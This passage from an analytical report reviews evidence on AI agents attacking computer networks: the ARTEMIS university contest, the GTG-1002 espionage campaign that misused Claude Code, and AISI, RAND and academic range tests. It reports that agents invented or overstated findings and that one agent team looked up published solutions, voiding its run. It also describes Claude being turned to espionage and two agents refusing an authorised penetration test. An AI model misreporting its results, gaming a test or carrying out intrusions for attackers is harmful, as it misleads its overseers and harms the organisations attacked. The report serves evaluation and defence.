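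Coates also used "discovery rate" for the 82%, which is the share of the agent's submissions that were valid. The agent must have discovered a far smaller share of the network's flaws. The ten professionals found 49 different flaws between them, most of which were each found by only one or two people. Even if all nine of ARTEMIS's valid findings were among the 49, it found only 18% of them. The best professional found at most 27%.

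### Endurance more than skill

GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and 19.4 in CyAgent (a simpler research agent). Lin and colleagues attribute these differences to the scaffold. Much of ARTEMIS's advantage was that it kept working for longer. CyAgent stopped in under two hours, and Jones reports that Codex stopped after 17 minutes. On a set of capture-the-flag tasks, where running for longer matters less, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference the researchers attribute to chance.

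Running longer only modestly increased the number of flaws found. Codex found four valid flaws in its 17-minute run, and ARTEMIS, running the same model for ten hours, found six. ARTEMIS earned most of its extra points because the flaws it found were more complex.

Incalmo, the toolkit that had enabled small models to take over simulated networks, did not repeat that success on the real one. It found nothing, even with a newer model, GPT-5, directing it. It stalled during reconnaissance because its fixed task structure did not suit the network.

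Two agents, Claude Code and a research system called MAPTA, refused the assignment. The same models never refused when run inside ARTEMIS, so a refusal by one product is weak evidence that its model will refuse in another.

### Characteristic errors

ARTEMIS reported false findings far more often than the professionals, even with a triager checking its work. The organisers rejected two of the professionals' 71 submissions and seven of the 22 from the two ARTEMIS versions. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a factory-set password because the server had returned a code that normally signals success. The server had sent it back to the login page, which anyone looking at a screen would have seen immediately.

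Graphical interfaces caused other failures. Eight of the ten professionals found they could take control of a Windows computer through a remote-control device attached to it. ARTEMIS examined the same kind of device, reported only minor misconfigurations and moved on. But working through text helped it with an old server whose web page would not open in modern browsers. Both versions of ARTEMIS got into that server, while the professionals gave up on it.

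To find out why ARTEMIS had missed some flaws, Lin and colleagues had the GPT-5 version look again for four of them, with five levels of hints and up to two hours per attempt. It found every flaw at least once, but succeeded in only eight of the 20 attempts. Given only the name of the host or general information, it succeeded in one of eight attempts. The researchers conclude that ARTEMIS had more trouble recognising a promising weakness than exploiting it, the same imbalance the Illinois group saw in GPT-4.

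The best professionals were also more likely to use one weakness to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to submit a finding and move on. This did not hurt its score much, because the contest awarded points for each flaw and set no final goal such as stealing a particular file. A spy or a ransomware gang needs a connected path to something valuable. The contest is therefore better evidence of how widely an agent can search than of how well it can carry an attack through to the end.

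### What permission left untested

The student account and private connection gave every contestant access that an outside attacker would have had to obtain. The rules also banned phishing (tricking people into giving up access) and anything likely to disrupt the network.

The defenders' role matters more, because the university's IT staff knew about the study and manually approved flagged actions that they would normally have stopped. The university had intrusion detection and EDR on its riskier systems, but the researchers do not report how many actions needed this approval. The contest therefore doesn't show whether ARTEMIS would have lasted ten hours against defenders who were trying to remove it, especially since running several scans and probes at once can easily attract attention.

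Ten hours is also short compared with a penetration test, which usually takes one to two weeks, or espionage, which may take months. More time might have helped ARTEMIS, which doesn't tire, or the professionals, who were better at building on what they had found.

Several of the critical findings in the ARTEMIS test were default passwords that nobody had changed, and a researcher watched every agent throughout, ready to shut it down. Jones, writing for Gray Swan AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, therefore overstates the result by claiming that ARTEMIS succeeded in a "hardened" environment and "without human oversight". ARTEMIS did choose its own actions, since no researcher had to intervene and nobody told it what to try next. But it needed the IT staff's cooperation to carry some of them out.

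### An espionage campaign without permission

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* puts the number at four.

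Four out of 30 is not a proper success rate, because some of the failures may be attacks that the group never had time to finish. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, testified that the company detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. It then banned accounts as it found them. There is also no comparison with a human team attacking the same organisations.

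The group had built a framework around Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the framework broke the attack into small technical tasks for copies of Claude, which mostly used standard open-source tools. Claude mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. It worked on several targets in parallel and kept records that let the group resume an attack days later. One system thus carried out nearly the whole attack chain on live networks, including the lateral movement that Singer and colleagues had studied on simulated ones.

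It is less clear how much of the planning Claude did. Anthropic describes Claude in one passage as the orchestrator that divided up the attacks, and in another as an "execution engine" inside a larger automated system whose own logic tracked the attack and moved it from one phase to the next. An ordinary program may therefore have done some of the coordination that people credit to the model.

People chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. Anthropic estimates in its public summary of the campaign that this came to "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" for each attack.

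Claude made errors much like those of ARTEMIS. It often overstated its findings and occasionally invented them. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, because the operators had to check everything.

| | University contest | GTG-1002 campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Starting access | Student account and private connection | Attackers broke in from outside |
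| Defenders | Knew about the test and let flagged actions through | Had no known agreement with the attackers; Anthropic does not describe their defences |
| Goal | As many serious flaws as possible | Useful intelligence |
| People's role during the attack | Watched the agents and approved flagged actions | Chose targets and approved major steps |
| Who established what happened | Researchers and university IT staff | Anthropic |
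| Public evidence | Methods, scores, code and a list of findings | A narrative account without technical indicators |

### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

The best-known claim about the campaign is that AI did 80 to 90 percent of it, but Anthropic has applied the figure to several things. The full report applies it to "tactical work" and says that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the "total effort". The public summary applies it to the campaign. Graham applied it to the campaign's tasks in his written testimony, and to the work that had previously required humans in his spoken testimony. The percentage for one operation could easily differ on each measure. For example, choosing which ministry to attack is one task out of hundreds but a large part of the campaign's strategy.

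Anthropic says it inferred the figure from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but it gives no rule for counting. Several requests per second is good evidence that nobody was typing them. It doesn't show how much of the work the AI did, since an agent may make hundreds of trivial requests for every choice that matters.

The figure does not seem to be a share of time. In one of the report's examples, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spends two to ten minutes reviewing its work. In another, Claude spends two to six hours extracting data from a database, and the operator spends five to 20 minutes. If the operator's shorter times go with Claude's shorter times, and the longer with the longer, the operator's share of the working time was about 3–5%.

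The 80 to 90 percent figure could be closer to a share of labour. Graham estimated that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human operator, which would make the AI's share ten out of eleven, or 91%. He called this estimate preliminary and gave the 80 to 90 percent figure to illustrate it. It is therefore reasonable to read the figure as labour saved, but outsiders can't check that reading.

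On any of these readings, the figure describes the attacks once they were running, so we learn little from it about the preparation. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part of the system, and that people did it. Because a framework can be reused, the human work of building it matters less with each new target, and hardly at all by the hundredth.

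### Were the human decisions the decisive ones?

Human decisions mattered in one sense, because the attacks stopped until someone made them. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude did not move from mapping a target to testing it for weaknesses until a person had reviewed the results. Graham testified that the attack "still fundamentally required a human operator" at several points. The campaign therefore had a human in the loop, although Anthropic's summary describes it as an attack "executed without substantial human intervention".

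It is harder to tell whether the AI needed these people or the group just wanted them there. A spy agency has good reason to have a person approve each intrusion, because getting caught inside a foreign ministry has political consequences. If the operators accepted nearly everything Claude recommended, the group could have removed the approval points and lost little, but if they often rejected or corrected its recommendations, the campaign may have depended on a few minutes of human judgement.

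Errors compound even over five approval points. If Claude alone had made the decision at each point and been right 80% of the time, and any wrong choice had ended the attack, only about a third of attacks would have got past all five. But the 80% is invented, and a real estimate would require knowing how often the operators overruled Claude, which Anthropic has not reported.

The false findings suggest that at least some of the checking was necessary. A program could have caught some errors, such as invented passwords, by trying them. Recognising that a supposedly secret document is already public takes more knowledge. ARTEMIS had an automatic checker, and nearly a third of its submissions were still wrong. Without people checking the findings, an attacker using the models of late 2025 would probably have acted on many more false leads.

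Even if people made the decisive choices, doing so took them very little time. In Anthropic's two examples taken together, three to ten hours of Claude's work required seven to 30 minutes of human attention. At that ratio, one operator could in principle supervise about 20 attacks at once. The campaign is therefore stronger evidence that AI lets attackers carry out more attacks than that it lets them carry out attacks they otherwise couldn't. Graham confirmed that it involved no fundamentally new techniques.

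### The dispute over the evidence

Security researchers quickly objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers or the fingerprints of their files, which other organisations can look for in their own records. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing tools already detected the techniques it described. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

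Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others it had agreements with, but did not want to make them public. Graham later told the House committee under oath that the recipients included other leading AI developers, and that Anthropic had also notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

Private sharing answers part of the objection because it helps the organisations that receive the information, but everyone else still can't search for the same attackers or check Anthropic's account. Publishing indicators such as server addresses would not have settled the argument about autonomy, however. Server addresses can show that an attack took place and may link it to a known group, but not how much of the work Claude did. The best evidence for that is in Anthropic's own usage records.

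Jen Easterly, a former director of the American government's cybersecurity agency, raised the more important objection. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign, but pointed out that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had to step in, where the model had invented things or how reliable its output was. Standard scanning programs already send many requests per second without AI. Anthropic did not compare the campaign with the same tools run by conventional automation, which would be necessary to judge what Claude added.

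Others questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested to a worried senator that people seeking "regulatory capture" (rules that favour established companies) were manipulating him. Anthropic does have political aims, and Graham used the same testimony to argue for restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. But Meta competes with Anthropic, and we can't judge whether the account is true from either company's interests.

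Only part of the evidence for the attribution to China is public. Klein cited overlaps with the servers and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, and targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop work during a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence he could not reveal. A Chinese embassy spokesperson dismissed the attribution as "unfounded speculation", and Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* noted at the time that independent agencies had not confirmed it.

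Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would risk detection by using an American company's model, and speculated that they wanted to be seen. A simpler possibility is that they thought Claude Code was the best tool and expected to avoid detection for longer.

Anthropic also corrected its account of the campaign's speed. Its summary first claimed "thousands of requests per second", which the company changed the next day to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a rate perhaps a thousand times lower. Lee, who works for the security training organisation SANS, still repeated the original figure over a month later in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*. Lee also argues that the targets could not have seen the early stages because these took place inside Anthropic's systems. That is true of Claude's reasoning and the exploits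 it wrote, but Claude also scanned the targets' systems, which leaves traces there.

Later official documents gave the account more authority but added little independent evidence. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) used the more cautious description "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", but drew on Anthropic's report. Graham's sworn testimony added detail, but it also came from Anthropic. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, lists the campaign step by step, but its entry restates what Anthropic published. Stronger confirmation would have to come from a victim, a government with its own intelligence, or a company that received the private indicators and found the same attackers in its own records.

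## Simulated company networks taken over end to end, spring 2026

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had carried out an attack on a simulated company network, from the first survey of the network to the final goal, without anyone approving steps along the way. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. Neither the university contest nor the espionage campaign showed an AI doing this. Anthropic had given the model only to selected organisations, which used it to look for flaws in important software.

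### The two ranges

The Last Ones simulates a company network with about 20 hosts in four sections. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no passwords and must reach a protected database, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do the same.

The 32 steps are checkpoints along a mostly fixed route, which TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* outlines. The agent surveys the network, exploits a website, steals passwords and moves from host to host. Later it must work out what a program does without seeing its source code, exploit a command-and-control system, and tamper with the automated process that builds the company's software. Finally, it copies data out. The later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge, so an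 agent that reaches step 16 has probably done much less than half the work.

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. It has only seven steps, but the agent has to get through ordinary IT systems before it reaches the controls.

On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. Mythos Preview's three complete attempts account for 96 of its 220 total steps, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18. If every step had been equally likely to end an attempt, a model that finishes 30% of the time would have averaged about 12 steps in its failed attempts. Mythos Preview's failures seem to have come later, where the steps are harder, though seven failures are too few to be sure.

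Mythos Preview failed every attempt at Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the IT part of the range, so AISI warned against concluding that the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment.

At the end of April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in two of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, puts GPT-5.5's score at three of ten. By then AISI had also tested a newer checkpoint (a saved version) of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. Anthropic's partners also received this checkpoint, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

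If an attack had 32 independent, equally difficult steps, a model would need to succeed at each step 96.3% of the time to complete 30% of its attempts, and 98.4% of the time to complete 60%.

### What ten attempts can tell

A model that completes three attempts in ten does not necessarily have a 30% chance of success. A model with a true rate of 15% would sometimes get three by luck, and so would one with a true rate of 50%. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval suits small numbers of attempts. If a model succeeds in a share p of n attempts, the interval runs between these two values:

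(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. Three successes in ten attempts then give 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%.

The table includes two results from July. One is for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. That result comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The other is AISI's result for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 5, which the blogger onyxdigital reported in *It was in the system card*.

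| Model on The Last Ones | Attempts completed | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| GPT-5.5, April result | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| GPT-5.5, May result | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8 of 10 | 49–94% |

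These intervals are too wide to rank models that finished close together. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) took GPT-5.5's two completions against Mythos Preview's three as a sign that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected. The two models may have been equally good, but these scores would also be unsurprising if one were several times as reliable as the other.

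Even the newer checkpoint's six completions, against the earlier one's three, are weak evidence of improvement on their own. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes in 20 attempts between them, the newer one would get at least six of the nine about 18% of the time. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

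The gap between Mythos Preview and its predecessors is much better established. Six earlier models completed none of their 40 attempts with the full token budget, while Mythos Preview completed three of 10. If Mythos Preview had been no better than the earlier models, there would have been less than a 1% chance that all three successes were its own.

These calculations can't show whether The Last Ones happened to suit the model. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, includes scores from CyScenarioBench, Irregular's private set of multi-stage attacks. Mythos Preview fully completed 29.2% of its runs, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed none. Mythos Preview's success was therefore not limited to AISI's range, although Irregular's scenarios are also simulations.

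### How much the token budget matters

AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded no completions, even by Mythos Preview.

AISI and Irregular had already seen signs of this on separate tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes giving models 10 to 50 times the usual token budget and a way to condense the record of their work to fit their limited working memory. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve an additional 8% or so of AISI's tasks. Until late 2025, models had mostly wasted extra tokens because they lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. Models released since November 2025 made much better use of them.

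However, because each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points, going from 50 million to 100 million tokens helps only about as much as going from one million to two million, while using 50 times as many extra tokens. Irregular therefore suggests measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for most attempts to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake.

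Attempts cost little in absolute terms. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token attempt at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and estimates $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. None of these four models completed The Last Ones, so the figures don't show what a successful attempt would cost.

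AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to complete it, across 78 of its own tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. Token use rose roughly in proportion to human time, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. At that rate, a 20-hour attack should take tens of millions of tokens, which fits the 30 million that The Last Ones required.

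AISI finds that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it works. On a set of health questions, where checking is harder, models soon stopped improving when given more. Extra computing would probably also help less on a network where failed attempts raise alarms.

### A measure the newest models outran

To compare progress across many models, AISI calculates a cyber time horizon similar to METR's, but with self-contained security tasks and a success rate of 80%. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that results for old and new models are comparable. Under these conditions, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

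In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. If a horizon starts at *H* and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*). Starting from 16 minutes:

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 45 minutes | About 2 hours |
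| 4.7 months | 94 minutes | About 9 hours |

The faster estimate does not depend on any single model, since leaving one out moves it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software tasks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals on its own set of attack tasks and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. These groups used different tasks and partly different success thresholds, so their rough agreement lends the estimate some support.

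Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did far better than either of AISI's trends predicted. Finding the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80% requires tasks that the model often fails. AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt, even with the small token budget. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. AISI could therefore tell that both models had long time horizons but could not determine their length, and it did not know whether the results marked a one-off jump or a new, faster trend.

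The token cap also affects how fast progress appears to be. In July, AISI estimated the time horizon of frontier models at roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, because newer models benefit more from extra tokens.

Both of those horizons are uncertain. Fourteen hours is longer than the longest task AISI had reported in May, so the estimate probably extrapolates beyond the data. Two hours is hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's perfect record on tasks of eight hours or more under the same cap. AISI took the two-hour figure from a trend across several models, which may explain part of the difference.

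A model can complete some attacks longer than its horizon. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a horizon of 16 minutes would take about 29 months to reach 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed a 20-hour range about half a year after Sonnet 4.5 appeared. However, it had 40 times as many tokens as the horizon tests allow and succeeded in three of ten attempts, well short of 80%.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

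Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into a single cyber index to try to get around the limits of any one test. On this index, Mythos Preview scored what the trend since early 2025 would have predicted for a model released about seven months later, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of one to five months.

Mythos Preview scores higher on the index, but the two intervals overlap. The index also doesn't independently confirm AISI's results, because it includes AISI's puzzles and ranges, and the ranges contributed a good deal to Mythos Preview's lead.

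Epoch AI also explains why well-informed people disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. Some had seen tests of an early checkpoint, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, while others had seen results for the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners. Both models also scored close to the maximum on several older benchmarks, which left little room for a difference to show.

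Most of the benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a flaw rather than find one. Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview a clear advance in exploitation. Earlier models could rarely use a flaw to run their own code on the target, but Mythos Preview often could.

The evidence that it is much better at finding flaws is weaker. In May 2026, 21 organisations that had used the model published serious flaws at a rate 262% above their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the effort, so these organisations were also searching much harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

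The results for curl, a program for transferring data, support this doubt. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. But curl is only one program, and it has been audited unusually heavily. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws are serious.

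Finding flaws, GPT-4's major weakness in 2024, therefore no longer seems to be the main obstacle, at least in source code. Finding a weak point on a large live network is a different problem, and ARTEMIS still struggled with it in late 2025.

Completing The Last Ones does not seem to require the most advanced exploitation skills. In the British and American institutes' joint test, Kimi K3 could not use any of 41 real flaws in part of the Chrome browser to run its own code, while the best models succeeded with an average of 20. Kimi K3 still completed The Last Ones once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes the model as substantially behind its contemporary Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, but AISI found the two comparable on The Last Ones.

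A likely explanation is that the range depends more on keeping a long plan going than on writing difficult exploits, which would make it a better test of coordination than of technical skill. AISI points out that the step at which a model stalls does not show which ability it lacked, so it is hard to be certain.

### What AI adds for beginners

In AISI's tests, specialists set up the agents, and nobody measured uplift, which is how much better an ordinary person would do with AI than without it. AISI commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to study this. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The participants, who ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, worked on three attack chains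 involving networks, operating systems and software flaws. Half could use AI chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half worked without AI.

AI access made little measurable difference to whether people completed an attack chain. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and five points higher among technical participants. Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. Most of these differences were too small to rule out chance, given the number of participants.

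The AI may still have helped. RAND's summary does not give the size of each group, but if novices made up half the participants, about 39 had AI and 39 did not. With groups of that size and completion rates near 50%, a difference would have to reach about 22 percentage points to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of 18 points.

Novices gained most from the chatbots on the first questions in each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues put down to AI giving them some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Refusals may have limited how much the chatbots helped. Half the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times to get an answer.

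A few months later, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which were publicly available in April 2026. The agent solved each one in less than an hour, for a total of under $20, while people in the trial had had eight hours. RAND's researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

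RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code can now complete these challenges. The experiment supports this for the technical work, but no novices took part. Real beginners might choose an unsuitable target or give up when the agent got stuck, and they would also have to find a victim, which the challenges did not require. RAND also replaced both the 2025 models with newer ones and chatbots with an agent that runs commands itself. Its results therefore don't show how much each change contributed, though this hardly matters to an attacker, who gets both together.

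### From a restricted model to a downloadable one

When Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones, only selected organisations could use it. Kimi K3 did so about three months later, and Moonshot AI then released the model for anyone to download. A developer can monitor and ban users of a model that runs on its own servers, but not users of downloaded copies. In the joint test, Kimi K3's built-in safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The institutes had to switch off some of the safeguards that are active in the public versions of the American models to test them fully.

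Open-weight models probably trail the best closed ones by more than three months. Kimi K3's one completion could have been luck, so its average of 17 steps across all ten attempts is a more reliable measure. That average is close to that of Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, and well below the 28.5 steps that the best American models were averaging by July. AISI similarly estimated that two earlier open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

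### What the ranges leave open

AISI's main conclusion is that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once it has access to them. UK AISI and CAISI reached the same conclusion about Kimi K3. They noted that the range is also easier than reality because its designers built in a route to the goal.

Later tests have begun to remove that advantage. In FrontierCyber, a set of tests by Irregular, models have to break into current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models can therefore increasingly succeed without planted flaws, at least against single products.

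The absence of defenders is harder to make up for. AISI expects ranges without defences to become so easy that they no longer distinguish between the best models. It has since added another range, Zero Energy, and in April it announced plans for tests with active monitoring, endpoint detection and response (EDR), and real-time responses to attacks. AISI wrote that until it had results from such tests, it could not "say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

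## Tests with stronger defences, 2026

In October 2025, *PACEbench* (2025) reported that none of seven leading models could get past defences in a set of simulated attacks. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had taken over a hardened company network in every run they completed. Between those dates, several groups tried to add what The Last Ones had lacked. Some used larger or more realistic networks, while others added security software or an AI defender. None of these groups measured whether an AI attacker could beat a human security team.

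### More realistic networks

In 2025, the Singapore Armed Forces took part in CIDeX, an exercise in which teams defended a simulated network for three days. Experts needed up to 30 person-months to prepare two of the attacks. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI tools could do this work instead. The network had 46 hosts in four sections, and 37 of them ran Windows, which MHBench does not include.

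The researchers began with two existing tools, both running Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cochise specialises in attacks on networks of several hosts, and OpenHands is a general coding agent. Each had three runs of two to five and a half hours. Both mapped the network, but neither got as far as lateral movement. Cochise never broke in, while OpenHands broke in on every run but lost its connection eight times in total. After each loss, it repeated the break-in and went back to exploring, whereas an experienced tester would have made the connection stable first.

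Older systems often failed because they lost track of what they had done. Tung and colleagues saw little of this and attributed failures to poor judgement instead. Cochise, for example, ruled out an exploit because the target's software version did not match, although only trying it could have shown whether it worked. OpenHands searched only one small part of the internal network.

Infrastructure problems ended every run, so more time might have helped. Three failures in three attempts are also weak evidence, since the Wilson interval for the true success rate extends to 56%.

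The researchers then built AEGIS, which has administrator access to every host before the attack starts. It lists the software on each host, looks up published exploits and tries each one separately. Because models often misjudge their own success, a program checks whether the agent has left a file on the target. AEGIS then searches for a chain of working exploits. Each trial in this search is a real attack that takes 10 to 20 minutes, and when one fails, AEGIS goes back and tries another route.

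With this help, the open-weight model Kimi K2 found a route through several hosts to the domain controller, the server that manages accounts and permissions on a Windows network. Tung and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the inside information. That is plausible, but they also changed the model and the search method, so the experiment doesn't show how much the information contributed.

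Six human teams defended against AEGIS's attacks in the exercise, but the researchers measured how useful the training was, not whether AEGIS could beat the defenders. The 75 participants in the final sample rated the AI-generated attacks about as believable and challenging as the human-written ones. AEGIS's attacks reached three or four hosts, while the human-written ones reached 11 and 28. AEGIS also needed human guidance to keep security software from detecting its malicious files.

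If poor judgement is the main problem, an expert's plan should help. In *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), Mamun, Gaber and colleagues tested this on a live Windows network with endpoint protection. They divided one attack into nine tasks and another into ten. Agents either improvised, followed a plan they had written themselves, or followed an expert's plan.

Agents completed more tasks when given the expert's plan but still failed often. They got commands wrong and mishandled passwords, and instability in the test network caused some failures. Good planning was therefore not enough, which matches the earlier finding that Claude Sonnet 3.5 could plan an attack on MHBench but could not do all the technical work.

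The endpoint protection was less of an obstacle than it sounds, because both attacks start with administrator access to one host, and the first task in the simpler attack includes switching off that host's protection. An agent that did this could then work on that host with much less risk of detection.

Using several agents did not clearly help either. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a commercial training network with 15 machines and 27 flags. A single agent captured 14 flags in about eight hours, and so did an agent with helpers that worked separately. A team whose members could message each other captured 19, but the researchers invalidated that run because the agents had looked up published solutions, and they could verify only 14 of the flags. These are the best results for each arrangement, so the comparison is rough.

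### Low scores alongside completed ranges

GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in April 2026, but it scored poorly on a broader test published in June. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) collected 110 flaws in 15 real web applications and built eight company-like networks with 156 internal hosts for *AgentCyberRange*. Some of the networks included security software or honeypots, decoy systems that expose anyone who attacks them. The researchers, at Fudan University in China, tested six combinations of model and scaffold. The best was GPT-5.5 running in Codex, which solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the post-exploitation tasks, which involve spreading through a network after breaking in.

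Both results can be right because they measure different things. To complete The Last Ones, an agent has to follow one route to the end. The AgentCyberRange score is the share of flaws and hosts that an agent exploits, and a real attacker may need only a small share. The web applications have about seven flaws each. If an agent had an independent 16.1% chance of exploiting each flaw, it would exploit at least one in about 71% of applications. The true figure is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster on the easier applications, and not every flaw lets an attacker in.

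The agents also started the basic version of the test with only the address of the website or of the network's entry point, and many of the services they found had no flaw. With more specific hints, the success rates rose to 33.0% on the web tasks and 46.3% on the network tasks. The most generous hints for the web tasks included the vulnerable pages and the type of flaw on each. Finding the flaws was therefore a large part of the difficulty, but the agents still failed at two thirds of the web tasks with this help.

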